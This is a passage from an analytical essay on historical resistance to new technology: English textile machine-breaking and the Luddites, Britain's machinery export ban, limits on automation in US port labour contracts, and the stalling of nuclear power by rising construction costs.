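The riots of 1787 had larger consequences. Joseph Brookhouse had invented a machine for spinning worsted, a yarn made from combed wool, and two Leicester manufacturers, John Coltman and Joseph Whetstone, became his partners. One of the partners, probably Coltman, tried to reassure the hand-spinners. He offered to limit the number of spindles for two years, and even to set the machine aside until competitors adopted similar ones, but the spinners did not accept his offer.

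Ten days of rioting and unrest followed. Crowds attacked the partners' houses, destroyed Whetstone's stock and burned a machine in Market Harborough. Coltman's son later wrote that the magistrates refused to protect the partners until they signed an agreement not to spin worsted by machine within 50 miles of Leicester. Fear of unemployment was only part of the reason. The partners were religious dissenters while the town's rulers were Anglicans, and some of those rulers were manufacturers with an interest in keeping out a better process.

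The *Leicester Journal* warned within days that violence might drive the whole industry elsewhere. Wykes finds that this happened. Leicester spun worsted by hand for more than ten years, while manufacturers developed machine spinning in Nottinghamshire, Warwickshire, Worcestershire, Yorkshire and as far north as Aberdeen. Even a 50-mile ban was far too small to prevent this. Leicester's hosiers had to buy yarn from these places because local hand-spinners could not make enough.

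### Lancashire's appeal to Parliament

Only Parliament could have banned the machines everywhere in Britain, and Lancashire's cotton spinners had already asked it to act. In 1767, crowds there had attacked the spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that spun several threads at once. Its inventor, James Hargreaves, moved to Nottingham. In 1779, several thousand people attacked machines across north-west Lancashire, including those at a factory belonging to Richard Arkwright, whose larger machines ran on water or horse power. One of his partners put their losses at £4,400. The Peel family also left the area after crowds twice wrecked their factory near Blackburn, according to Cotton Town's *Social Unrest*.

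Some opponents of the large machines supported small ones, so they wanted to influence which machines were used as well as to delay the technology. James Ogden, who described the Manchester cotton industry in 1783, traced the attacks on water-powered machines to people who had made good profits from earlier machines and then lost income to the larger ones. In his account, one of them complained at an alehouse, and his drunken companions resolved to destroy the new machines. Daniels, in *The early English cotton industry*, reports that witnesses before Parliament in 1780 defended jennies with 24 spindles, which poor people owned.

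To calm the rioters in 1779, the magistrates and manufacturers of Wigan promised to take their complaints to Parliament, and the use of machines driven by water or horses stopped in the meantime. The spinners' petition reached the House of Commons in April 1780. Cotton manufacturers in and around Manchester warned in a counter-petition that if Parliament favoured the spinners, manufacturers abroad would use the machines. This is an early statement of the argument from international competition. A parliamentary committee sided with the manufacturers, and the Commons agreed without opposition.

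The manufacturers who warned in 1780 that their industry would leave had an obvious interest in saying so. In 1785, opponents of Arkwright's patent in Manchester warned that the cotton industry would move to Ireland and Scotland if the courts upheld the patent. Daniels thinks this was very unlikely as long as Arkwright could prevent it. People who make such threats can exaggerate, but the 1780 warning was more credible, since Leicester's worsted spinning soon did move to other parts of Britain.

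Parliament had authority over all the rivals within Britain, whereas the competition argument assumes that nobody does. It had banned gig mills nationally in 1551, so competition between counties did not make a national ban impossible. Foreign competition gave Parliament a reason to refuse a ban, but so did the evidence that cotton manufacture had doubled in ten years and that weavers' wages had risen.

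### The Luddites

Machine-breaking intensified in 1811, when attacks began in Nottinghamshire in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. According to the National Archives' *Record revealed*, the movement spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire in 1812 and later to Leicestershire and Derbyshire. The Luddites also petitioned, held protests and wrote to officials.

The Luddites had different grievances in different places. The stocking frames that knitters broke in the Midlands were hardly new. Cunningham explains in *The Industrial Revolution* that nobody had improved the frame much and that most knitters hired theirs and worked at home. Breaking frames was the most obvious way to take revenge on an employer. In Yorkshire, shearmen attacked the gig mills and shearing frames that were replacing them, so only part of the Luddite movement is useful evidence about resistance to new technology. A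 knitter who wanted better pay could have a practical reason to break an old frame, which helps explain why the historian Hobsbawm, in *The machine breakers*, complained that other writers had dismissed the movement as a "pointless, frenzied" revolt.

In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the government ordered in 12,000 troops, according to Desmet and Parente's VoxEU summary of their work. Riots discourage employers in the area from installing machines, because those who do may lose their factories. The state largely removed this deterrent by protecting employers and threatening rioters with hanging.

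Competition may also have influenced the timing of resistance. According to research cited by Desmet and colleagues, workers turned against machines only after Britain cut off trade with France in 1811, and the violence stopped after trade reopened in 1817. In their model, losing export markets leaves employers with less profit to overcome resistance. Likewise, opposition to scribbling machines in the West of England ended in 1795 after a trade boom. But according to the same research, troops, wage concessions and cheaper food also helped end the Luddite attacks. Leicester's riot of 1773 followed several bad harvests, and the Lancashire attacks of 1779 came when war had closed export markets and put many spinners out of work. Hunger and a lack of other jobs give workers good reason to resist machines, whether or not their employers can afford to compensate them.

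### Britain's ban on exporting machines

While the British government protected machines at home, it tried to keep them from manufacturers abroad. Under George III, anyone who recruited a skilled worker to go overseas faced a £500 fine and a year in prison for each worker, and £1,000 and two years for a repeat offence, according to a notice in The Gazette, the government's official newspaper. The notice set similar penalties for exporting machines, tools, models or plans used in making cotton, steel or iron. In *On the Exportation of Machinery*, the mathematician Charles Babbage wrote that the reason usually given for the policy was fear that foreigners would use improved British machines to compete with British manufacturers. He thought the policy sacrificed the people who made machines.

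Some manufacturers guarded their secrets too. Manchester's Committee for the Protection of Trade published frequent warnings about foreigners who had come to learn the town's methods. Arkwright admitted in 1782 that he had described his machines obscurely in his 1775 patent, and claimed he had done so to keep the machines out of other countries. He lost the patent for a time because a court ruled in 1781 that the description was inadequate.

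The ban on exporting machines was hard to enforce because a skilled worker could carry a design abroad in his head. Parliament let skilled workers emigrate freely from 1824 but kept restrictions on exporting machinery. *Exportation of machinery*, Hansard's record of an 1826 Commons debate, contains a complaint that many workmen were taking jobs in France and elsewhere to build machines that foreigners would otherwise have bought from Britain. Machine makers had reason to stress the problem because they wanted the ban lifted. Their complaint still makes sense, since a foreign manufacturer who could not buy a British machine could hire someone to build it once the workers were free to leave. Parliament ended the ban in 1843.

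The policy may have delayed foreign competitors for some years, though probably by less than its seventy-year duration suggests. Unlike a guild's veto, it was meant to keep the machines' competitive gain for Britain, so a successful ban would have increased the pressure on other countries to get them.

### What resistance gained and cost

Hand-spinners in Leicester delayed machinery there by more than ten years, and shearmen in the West of England delayed it by nearly twenty. Daniels sees no reason to think that the attacks of 1767 and 1779 in Lancashire obstructed the new spinning machines, although Wigan suspended the use of some for a time. None of these efforts kept the machines out of Britain as a whole.

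Leicester lost the chance to lead in machine spinning, but its hosiery trade continued with yarn from elsewhere. The West of England seems to have lost more. Around the end of the eighteenth century, the West Riding of Yorkshire overtook it in woollen cloth, and Desmet and Parente call resistance to gig mills and scribbling machines a major reason. They contrast the region with the West Riding, which had no organised guilds to block machines. This contrast is probably too sharp, because Yorkshire workers also resisted, petitioning against scribbling machines in 1786 and breaking shearing frames in 1812. The West Riding may also have had other advantages, so we cannot judge from its rise how much resistance alone harmed the West of England's trade.

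A delay of ten or twenty years could matter a great deal to workers. Ten years would let an older spinner keep earning while the children learned another trade. In *A Petition Against Machinery* (1786), Yorkshire cloth workers asked how men who lost their work would support their families and what trade their children should learn. Yorkshire cloth merchants replied in a 1791 statement, reproduced by Fordham University, that each new machine had alarmed workers at first and had then helped to raise wages.

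Evidence that Parliament heard in 1780 partly supports both sides. Weavers earned more because machines had made yarn plentiful. But a woman spinning cotton on a single spindle earned 3 to 5 pence a day, down from the 10 to 15 she could earn in the mid-1760s.

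## Cargo automation at American ports

Dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts of the United States have had a contract forbidding fully automated terminals since at least 2018, and the current one runs until 30 September 2030. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), is powerful. It also has an advantage over England's shearmen, who held out against gig mills for nearly two decades in a few counties, because a shipping line with goods for New Jersey cannot easily unload them in another country.

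### What the machines do and who uses them

At a conventional container terminal, a worker in the cab of a quay crane lifts each container off the ship. A driver takes it to the storage yard, where another crane operator stacks it to wait for a lorry or train. Rodrigue, Notteboom and Pallis, in their textbook on port economics, describe the machines that can take over these jobs. Automated guided vehicles carry containers between the quay and the yard, automated cranes on rails stack them, and sensors track each container's position. The textbook calls a terminal semi-automated if only the stacking is automatic, and fully automated if the vehicles are too. Even then, a person usually controls the quay crane, sometimes from an office. At the gate, cameras can read the numbers on lorries and containers, so a clerk only has to check them.

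Most ports have not bought heavy automated equipment. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Cumulative Number of Automated Terminals and Automated Surface* counts 77 automated terminals in 2025, less than a tenth of the world's main terminals. *The Impact of Automation on the Efficiency of Port Container Terminals* (Tsagkaris and Moschovou, 2025) reports an earlier count of 53, with 32 per cent in Asia, 28 per cent in Europe and 11 per cent in the United States.

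*Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by Congress's investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found automated cargo-handling equipment at four of the ten largest American ports and at nine of ten large foreign ones. The comparison overstates the gap somewhat, because GAO chose the foreign ports from the 21 busiest it had data for, and big ports have more reason to automate. One person GAO interviewed thought a terminal needed to handle at least 2.5 to 3 million twenty-foot container units a year to earn back the investment. Most American ports handle less than that. Labour agreements also contributed to the gap, and some European ports automated because they could not find enough workers.

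### The bargains of 1960

Before containers, gangs of longshoremen moved cargo in and out of ships in sacks, crates and barrels. Union rules set the size of a gang and sometimes required workers to handle the same load twice. In October 1960 the West Coast dockworkers' union, now called the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), gave up many of these rules in the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement. Employers could bring in machines and use smaller gangs. In return, they paid about $5 million a year into a fund that helped older men retire early and guaranteed workers a minimum income if machines cut their hours. Employers also promised not to lay off fully registered longshoremen because of the machines.

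This is closer than anything in the English wool trade to the model in which a guild accepts a machine once the profits cover its members' losses. It also shared that model's flaw, since the guarantees protected the registered men of 1960 but not casual workers or people who might have become longshoremen later. Growing trade made the guarantees cheaper to keep. The West Coast agreement still covers nearly 17,000 registered workers at 29 ports, according to PortNews' *250 watchmen authorise strike at busiest US container port complex*, although they move far more cargo than their predecessors. In 2008 the ILWU also accepted that employers could automate whole terminals.

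On the East Coast, containers led to a kind of leakage within the country, because people outside the union could now pack and unpack cargo at inland warehouses. In November 1960 arbitrators in New York ordered employers to pay for every ton that non-union labour packed or unpacked away from the pier. The rate was 35 cents on conventional ships and up to a dollar on ships fitted for containers. That award is still an appendix to the *Master Contract* between the ILA and the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents the employers. These "container royalties" work like a small penalty T on the new method, whereas West Coast employers paid a fixed sum for permission to use it.

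### The contract after the 2024 strike

The ILA went on strike for three days in October 2024 over pay and automation. The Maritime Executive reports that the union had said it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation at any port. In December, President-elect Donald Trump backed the union, writing that the money saved by automation was "nowhere near the distress, hurt, and harm" to workers (quoted in City Journal's *Unions Are Resisting Tech Advances That Make Ports More Efficient*). The two sides settled in early 2025. ILA (2025) announced that nearly 99 per cent of its members had voted for the contract, and USMX (2025) reported unanimous support among employers.

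The contract forbids much less than the union had demanded, so employers had reason to be pleased. It bans fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment, but defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction", which is far narrower than the textbook's definition. According to FreightWaves' *Does the ILA have a point in objecting to automation?*, the 2018 contract already contained nearly the same ban. The new contract also bans remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes at every port it covers.

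In the yard, employers may install more rail-mounted and rubber-tyred cranes and have people operate them remotely. An ILA member must be able to control each container's vertical and horizontal movement when the crane serves ships or lorries. While a terminal serves both at once, it needs at least one operator for each crane. This removes much of the reason to automate because, as Rodrigue and colleagues point out, a terminal saves on wages only if it can use fewer workers. The top basic wage rises from $39 an hour to $63 by October 2029, however, so the potential saving from each job removed grows.

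For other new technology, an employer must notify the union before buying it. The employer and the local union branch then have 120 days to agree on staffing. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute. If the committee also fails, the dispute goes to an arbitrator within another 30 days, and the arbitrator must decide within 30 days of the end of the hearing. The process can take up to about seven months, plus the hearing. The arbitrator's decision binds both sides, so the union can delay semi-automated equipment but has no final veto over it. Small changes that affect nobody's job can skip the procedure if both sides agree.

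A terminal that breaks these rules pays $10,000 a day into a local fund for dockworkers, and if it refuses to admit the violation, the ILA may stop work. These penalties depend on someone noticing the violation. In June 2024 the ILA complained that it had just discovered automatic gates at the port of Mobile, Alabama. Sources told FreightWaves the gates had been there since 2008. They may have been legal, because union members reportedly checked the gates' work by hand. Software would be even harder for the union to police than gates.

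Another weakness of the contract is that it binds only its signatories. The ILA sued the Virginia Port Authority in August 2025, alleging that automated yard cranes had been installed in Norfolk without the consultation the contract requires. Virginia law forbids the authority, as a state agency, to bargain with unions, so a separate operating company had joined the employers' alliance on its behalf. Chirls reports in *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation* that a federal judge dismissed the case in 2026. The union may refile, so the courts have not settled whether a port authority can buy equipment that its operating company has promised not to install without consultation.

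### Why the cargo stays

For ports, the competitive gain g from the two-country example is cargo won from other ports. Rotterdam and Singapore are more automated than New York, but neither can take New York's imports, because a container unloaded at either port would still have to cross an ocean to reach its buyer. The contract also covers ports from Maine to Texas, which makes it harder for one of them to undercut another by automating.

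The contract's charges suggest that the ILA and the employers know which cargo can go elsewhere. The contract charges no container royalty on a container that lands at an American port only to continue by sea to a foreign one. A shipping line could transfer such a container in the Bahamas or Jamaica instead. Since 2015, the charge on cargo to and from the Caribbean basin has been 55 cents a ton at several Florida and Gulf ports, where the usual combined charge was $5.10. The ILA and the employers explained that the full charge affected the ability of carriers using ILA workers to compete on certain routes. They gave up about nine-tenths of the charge where customers had alternatives, but this is not direct evidence about foreign ports, because the rivals may have been carriers using other American docks.

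On ordinary cargo, the royalty is too small to justify a long detour. At the full rate, it comes to $51 for a container holding ten tons. If a lorry costs, for example, $2 a mile, the owner would spend that much in about 25 miles. Royalties are only part of the cost of dock labour, but the expense of hauling cargo farther also discourages owners from taking a detour to avoid the rest.

Cargo for the Midwest can take more routes. Containers from Asia can land at Vancouver or Prince Rupert in British Columbia and reach Chicago by train, and Lázaro Cárdenas on Mexico's Pacific coast has a rail route to Texas. Some American imports already travel this way, so American ports are not fully sheltered from foreign competition. But these foreign ports could not take most of the trade. Los Angeles and Long Beach moved more than 20 million containers in 2025, according to Long Beach Post's *Strike vote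 by security workers threatens to halt most cargo*, while Vancouver, Canada's largest port, handles about three and a half million a year. Shippers that divert cargo to Canada also still depend on union labor, and the ILWU's Canadian branch stopped work in British Columbia for nearly two weeks in July 2023.

Seattle and Tacoma face the most direct Canadian competition, yet in March 2026 Washington State's governor signed a law that makes permanent a ban on public funding for automated cargo equipment, including remotely operated equipment. The ban would otherwise have expired at the end of 2031, according to Chirls in *This U.S. state just banned public funding for port automation*. The law may change little, because it restricts public funding and not the equipment itself. A federal grant programme has a similar restriction on fully automated equipment that would eliminate jobs, and officials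 told GAO that they had rejected no applications under it between 2019 and 2022.

Diverting cargo between American coasts is easier, since ships from Asia can reach the East Coast through the Panama Canal. In 2022, while the ILWU was negotiating a contract, importers who feared a strike sent more cargo east, and for several months New York and New Jersey overtook Los Angeles as the busiest port. Congestion in Southern California also pushed cargo east. The East Coast had the stricter limits on automation, which suggests that importers cared more about delays than about whether the cranes were automated. Southern California has since recovered, and PortNews reports that its two big ports handled a record 2.04 million containers in September 2026.

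Shelter from competition also makes a strike threat more powerful. In autumn 2026, about 250 watchmen at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach voted to authorise a strike. Thousands of other ILWU members might have refused to cross their picket lines, which would have halted much of the work at ports that handle more than 31 per cent of the country's containerised cargo. The watchmen reached a tentative deal just before the deadline, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Los Angeles, Long Beach port workers avoid strike with last-minute deal* (2026). The publicly stated dispute was about pay and pensions, not automation. But importers had few other ways to bring in holiday stock, so the watchmen could threaten to strike without much fear of losing the cargo permanently.

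Limiting automation still has a cost. If American ports are more expensive to run than they need to be, importers and their customers probably pay most of the difference, because they cannot avoid the ports. Exporters are more exposed to competition, since foreign buyers can get cotton, for example, from another country.

### Whether automation makes ports more productive

According to Rodrigue and colleagues, terminal operators hoped automation would cut operating costs by 25 to 50 per cent and raise productivity by up to 30 per cent, but these expectations "remain unfulfilled". A 2021 review by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, found that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. According to a summary of the review in the shipping magazine Hansa (2021), a port's size, location and organisation mattered more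 than automation. Automation reduced spending on labour but raised spending on equipment, so whether it saved money overall depended largely on local wages.

Later research mostly points the same way. Tsagkaris and Moschovou studied 20 ports in and around the Mediterranean. They estimated each port's efficiency from how much cargo it handled relative to its equipment and infrastructure, then checked whether more automated ports were more efficient. Automation alone did not necessarily raise efficiency, but ports that handled more containers per ship performed better. According to ECTRI's *New CENIT report on Automated Container Terminals*, a report by the research centre CENIT found that recent studies and industry data pointed to lower productivity at automated terminals, though CENIT expects future technology to reverse this.

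Terminal operators are more positive. PortEconomics describes a survey answered by 32 of the world's 62 automated terminals, and according to Tsagkaris and Moschovou's summary, this line of research found that automation generally brought the expected benefits. However, operators who have spent heavily on machines may be reluctant to call them a mistake, and nearly half the terminals did not answer.

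Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Automated cranes can stack containers closer together, so a terminal with no room to expand can handle more cargo per acre even if each crane works slowly. One American operator told GAO that a ten-year rebuild had doubled its capacity and made its terminal the most productive in the country. Two other operators, one of them foreign, said their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years. GAO relied on interviews because it could not find enough studies to draw broad conclusions, and 25 of the 34 organisations it interviewed were ports or terminal operators.

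If automation offers so little benefit, the ILA's contract is weaker evidence of suppression than it appears. More than 90% of the world's main terminals have not automated, and most of those are not covered by an ILA contract. Some American operators told GAO that recovering the cost of automation could take 10 to 20 years or more, by which time the equipment might be worn out. Many East Coast ports would probably have kept their conventional cranes even without the contract.

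Automation does threaten union jobs, though. A machine that moves containers no faster can still be profitable if it replaces workers who earn $63 an hour. A study commissioned by the ILWU estimated that automation at two terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach had eliminated nearly 5 per cent of about 13,000 jobs, according to SupplyChainBrain. The International Transport Forum found that automation suits terminals with steady, guaranteed traffic. Captive cargo, which lets a port do without machines, may therefore also make them a safer investment. This remains uncertain, because people interviewed by GAO thought the opposite, that automation suits ports that mainly transfer containers between ships.

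The competition could also become stronger. Rodrigue and colleagues expect automation to spread quickly once about a quarter of terminals have adopted it, because the technology will then be proven. Worldwide adoption is still well below that level, but terminals automated from the quay crane to the gate have been the fastest-growing kind since 2021. The West Coast contract expires in July 2028 and the East Coast contract in September 2030, so both unions may soon have to negotiate over machines that work better than the ones they have held back so far.

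## Nuclear power

American opponents of nuclear power never won a national ban, but reactors became too expensive for most electricity companies to order. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), the only reactors that American companies have begun since 1978 and finished are two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The United States still gets about a fifth of its electricity from reactors.

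A nuclear plant splits uranium atoms and uses the heat to make steam, which drives a turbine. The fuel is cheap, so most of the cost of the electricity comes from building the plant. Anyone who makes construction slower or more expensive can therefore hold the technology back without banning it.

### Growth and falling costs

A nuclear reactor first supplied electricity to a public grid in 1954. Over the next two decades, electricity companies started building more and more nuclear capacity, and many people expected nuclear power to replace fossil fuels much as coal had replaced wood.

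Costs at first fell as the industry grew. Economists describe this with a learning curve, on which cost falls by a fixed share each time the total amount ever built doubles:

cost = cost of the first unit × (total built)^(−b)

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

For example, if reactors cost $5,000 per kilowatt of capacity when the industry has built one gigawatt, a learning rate of 20 per cent would reduce the cost to $4,000 after two gigawatts and $3,200 after four.

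*Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) covers seven countries that had built 58 per cent of the world's reactors. Until the late 1960s, each doubling of world capacity cut American construction costs by 23 per cent. In most of the other countries, each doubling cut costs by 27 to 35 per cent. Costs then began to rise, first in the United States and later elsewhere. After the reversal, each doubling raised American costs by 94 per cent.

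Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, criticise the data that Lang used. They doubt that falling costs for the earliest American reactors, which were small demonstration plants, reveal much about the large reactors of the 1970s. They also object that the data leave out interest, which matters a great deal for a plant that takes ten years to build. The early decline is therefore less certain than Lang's percentages suggest. The later increase is not in doubt, and including interest would make it steeper.

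### How a higher cost can stop a technology

New rules and local opposition slow construction. If a regulator changes a requirement when a plant is half finished, the builder may have to redesign it and tear out completed work. Meanwhile the company owes interest and has no electricity to sell. At 7 per cent interest, a debt of $1 billion grows to about $1.4 billion in five years and almost $2 billion in ten. Electricity companies then order fewer plants, so builders get less practice and costs stay high, which discourages further orders.

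Suppose that governments pay for the first few reactors, and that electricity companies will buy one only if it costs less than $2,800 per kilowatt, because coal is cheaper above that price. Suppose also that the learning rate is 20 per cent and that a new safety rule adds $1,000 per kilowatt.

| Total built (gigawatts) | Cost without the rule | Cost with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | $6,000 |
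| 2 | $4,000 | $5,000 |
| 4 | $3,200 | $4,200 |
| 8 | $2,560 | $3,560 |
| 16 | $2,050 | $3,050 |
| 32 | $1,640 | $2,640 |

Without the rule, companies start buying reactors by the time the industry has built eight gigawatts. If the rule arrives at that point, it raises the cost from $2,560 to $3,560 and orders stop. Reactors would be cheaper than coal at 32 gigawatts even with the rule, but the industry stops building before it gains that much experience. Repealing the rule twenty years later would bring the cost back to $2,560 only if builders still knew how to do the work.

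Nuclear power's higher cost removed the competitive gain from adopting it, so other countries did not need to cancel that gain with a penalty T, as they did in the two-country example. An electricity company that built a reactor would lose money to rivals that burned coal, so competition between companies helped to enforce the restraint.

The American record doesn't fit this account perfectly, because costs rose while companies were still building plants. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 American reactors and found that costs more than doubled with each doubling of American capacity. In three of the four most-built standard designs, the first plant was the cheapest. Something else was raising costs faster than builders' growing experience could lower them.

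### Why American reactors became expensive

AI Impacts blames regulation for making reactors slower and more expensive to build. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, and the rules often changed during construction. In its essay on the lessons of such cases, AI Impacts attributes a tenfold increase in American construction costs to safety oversight.

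The size of the cost increase is fairly uncontroversial. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, also put it at about tenfold between the 1960s and the 2000s. But they attribute it to a lack of standard designs and rising labour and material costs, as well as stricter rules.

Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to measure these causes separately. They first compared the cost of one reactor design in 1976 and 1987, using 61 categories of spending. About 72 per cent of the increase came from indirect costs, such as engineers' offices, supervisors and temporary buildings on the site. A worker survey from that period found that craft workers were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, often because they lacked tools or materials or because crews got in each other's way. The effects of bad management are hard to separate from those of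 regulation. These problems look like management failures, but according to a government database that the researchers cite, the rise in indirect costs was partly due to new safety rules and the rework they caused.

They then studied the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. They attributed about 30 per cent of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to inspectors and other safety staff interrupting the work. The full effect of safety regulation was probably larger, because the researchers counted stricter quality standards under research and development. The estimate also covers only one building and begins in 1976, when costs had already been rising for several years. Regulation could therefore have been the largest cause of the tenfold increase, though the study does not support the claim that safety oversight caused all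 of it.

Other evidence suggests that construction costs rose partly for reasons specific to nuclear power. In notes to the published version of *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates*, Lang compares reactors with coal plants, which needed the same kinds of labour and materials. Reactors begun in 1978 cost about seven times as much as those begun in 1968, while the cost of coal plants less than doubled over a longer period. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) links environmentalist politics in American states to higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. This is the pattern expected if local opposition raised costs, although states with such politics may also differ in other ways.

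Slower growth in electricity demand would have hurt the industry even if costs had stayed low. American electricity use grew by 7.3 per cent a year in the 1960s but only 2.8 per cent a year in the 1980s, according to Rhodium Group's *Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025). This lengthened the time it would take for demand to double from ten years to twenty-five. A company that ordered a reactor in 1970 could easily find it no longer needed one. Koomey and colleagues note that 40 per cent of American cancellations came before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, so the accident cannot have started the decline.

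Competition from cheap gas helps explain why American companies did not return to nuclear power after 2000, but it can't explain why they stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s. Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that American electricity generation from gas has more than tripled since 2000, while nuclear generation has stayed flat. He blames this partly on federal rules that treat gas more leniently. Gas plants are also much cheaper to build, which appeals to companies unsure of future demand.

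### Italy, Germany, France and South Korea

Italy gave up nuclear power by a referendum in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl reactor disaster in the Soviet Union. Between 70 and 80 per cent of voters took the anti-nuclear side on each of three questions. Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A government elected in 2008 planned new ones, but 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan in 2011, soon after the Fukushima accident in Japan.

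Germany took longer to abandon nuclear power. According to AI Impacts, a local campaign against a plant at Wyhl grew into a national movement that included the Green Party. Higher costs had already stopped new construction by 1982. A government that included the Greens later decided to close the existing plants gradually, but Angela Merkel's government reversed that decision. After Fukushima, Merkel changed course and set a 2022 deadline for closing the plants. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023, slightly late because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

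France responded to the 1973 oil crisis with a huge reactor-building programme, which its government announced without public or parliamentary debate. Reactors supplied about three-quarters of French electricity by 1989. Construction costs rose in France too, at least doubling by the 2000s. Liu and colleagues partly blame a decision in the 1980s to replace a proven American design with a French one.

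Nuclear construction costs fell in South Korea. The country began in 1972 by importing large foreign reactors and developed its own design only later. A single company now designs, builds, owns and runs all its plants. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* presents South Korea's falling costs as evidence that nuclear power does not inevitably become more expensive. Koomey and colleagues object that the figures come from the company itself and that nobody independent has audited them. China now provides some further evidence that costs need not rise. Liu and colleagues compiled public data on Chinese plants and found that construction costs had halved by the early 2000s and then stayed fairly stable. They credit steady rules, cheap state finance and locally made parts.

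These differences count against a strong version of the competition argument. Germany and Italy both border France, but France's reactors did not force either country to keep its own. Electricity is only one of many costs for most firms, and a country without reactors can import nuclear electricity from a neighbour. The competitive gain g that reactors gave one country over another seems to have been small.

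### What the restraint cost

The best estimates come from Germany, because economists could compare what happened as particular plants closed. A study by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, cited by AI Impacts, estimated that closing about half of Germany's nuclear plants raised operating costs by $1.6 billion a year, and caused $1.8 billion a year in damage from carbon emissions and 1,100 early deaths a year from air pollution. It put the benefits from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents at about $0.2 billion a year.

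AI Impacts estimates what the United States would gain if new reactors, built under better rules, replaced fossil fuels as the source of a fifth of its electricity. Replacing coal would save Americans about $16 billion a year in direct costs and prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year. Replacing gas would save little in direct costs and prevent about 2,000 early deaths a year. The coal scenario fits the 1980s better than today, since coal's share of American electricity fell from 45 to 20 per cent between 2010 and 2022. The estimate of direct savings relies partly on South Korean construction costs.

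Lang's worldwide estimates are far larger. He calculated that if the early learning rates had continued until 2015, reactors could by then have cost about a tenth of what they did. If countries had also kept adding reactors at the pace of the mid-1980s, the extra nuclear electricity would have replaced enough coal to prevent about 4 million deaths. If construction had instead kept accelerating as it did before 1976, the total would have been up to 9.5 million.

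The higher figure assumes that reactors would have supplied two-thirds of the world's electricity by 2015. The projected cost also extends an early American trend through about four more doublings, and few technologies keep getting cheaper at a constant rate for that long. Both totals assume 60 deaths for each terawatt-hour of coal power, a rough world average. AI Impacts uses 25, which would reduce the lower total to about 1.7 million deaths.

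Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, find that growth in the number of nuclear plants fell sharply after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, especially in democracies. According to Klement, in *Chernobyl killed 4 million people*, they estimate that the extra air pollution led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide by 2020, including 141 million in the United States. The American figure is doubtful. In the eight years before the accident, no American company began a reactor that it went on to finish, so Chernobyl can hardly have caused that halt, though it may have prevented a recovery.

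### Coal and gas as substitutes

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, reply that countries could restrain nuclear power because they had other ways to make electricity. The evidence mostly supports them. France, which had little oil of its own, built reactors fastest after oil became expensive. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* reports that the slowdown after the accident was greater in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves than in other democracies.

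Large fossil fuel reserves gave a country a cheap alternative to nuclear power. They may also have increased political opposition to reactors, because coal and gas companies had a reason to lobby against them. Makarin and colleagues find that after Chernobyl, donations from fossil fuel interests to members of Congress became strongly associated with votes against nuclear power. A substitute can therefore make holding back a technology politically easier as well as cheaper.

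Coal was a close substitute for nuclear power for people who bought and sold electricity, but not for society as a whole, because coal caused far more deaths. Those deaths hardly affected an electricity company's profits. AI Impacts regards this as the main reason to doubt that nuclear power was a strong temptation, since no company or official could collect most of the benefit of cleaner air. The case therefore shows that a society can forgo something very valuable, but it is weaker evidence about whether a firm or government would give up a large gain of its own.

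The reply also takes the price of nuclear power as given. Around 1970 reactors could compete with coal in many places, and coal's later advantage came partly from rising reactor construction costs. If Lang is roughly right about the learning that countries missed, reactors might eventually have become much cheaper than coal. Early restraint may therefore have kept nuclear power from becoming a technology that countries had to adopt to stay competitive. Nobody knows how much cheaper it would have become, because restraint also prevented the construction needed to find out.

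### The policy reversals of 2025 and 2026

Governments have recently become much more supportive of nuclear power. At a climate summit in 2023, 33 countries promised to triple nuclear power by 2050, which would mean going from about 440 reactors to roughly 1,300 (Deutch, *Non-Economic Matters Involved in Future Nuclear Deployment*, 2026). In May 2025, President Trump ordered a reform of the American nuclear regulator. The World Bank lifted its ban on funding nuclear energy the following month (Slashdot, *World Bank Lifts Ban on Funding Nuclear Energy in Boost to Industry*). By August 2026, the American government had offered $17.5 billion in financing for new plants (Alvarez & Marsal, *The New Nuclear Delivery Model*, 2026).

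Much of the new interest in nuclear power comes from data centres, including those that run AI. Technology firms are among the main backers of new American reactors, though the Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) warns of public opposition if nearby communities bear the risks and see little of the benefit. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that the push to weaken nuclear regulation could lead governments to tolerate more exposure to radiation. If electricity demand keeps growing quickly, doing without reactors will become more expensive, and restraint may be harder than it was when demand was flat.

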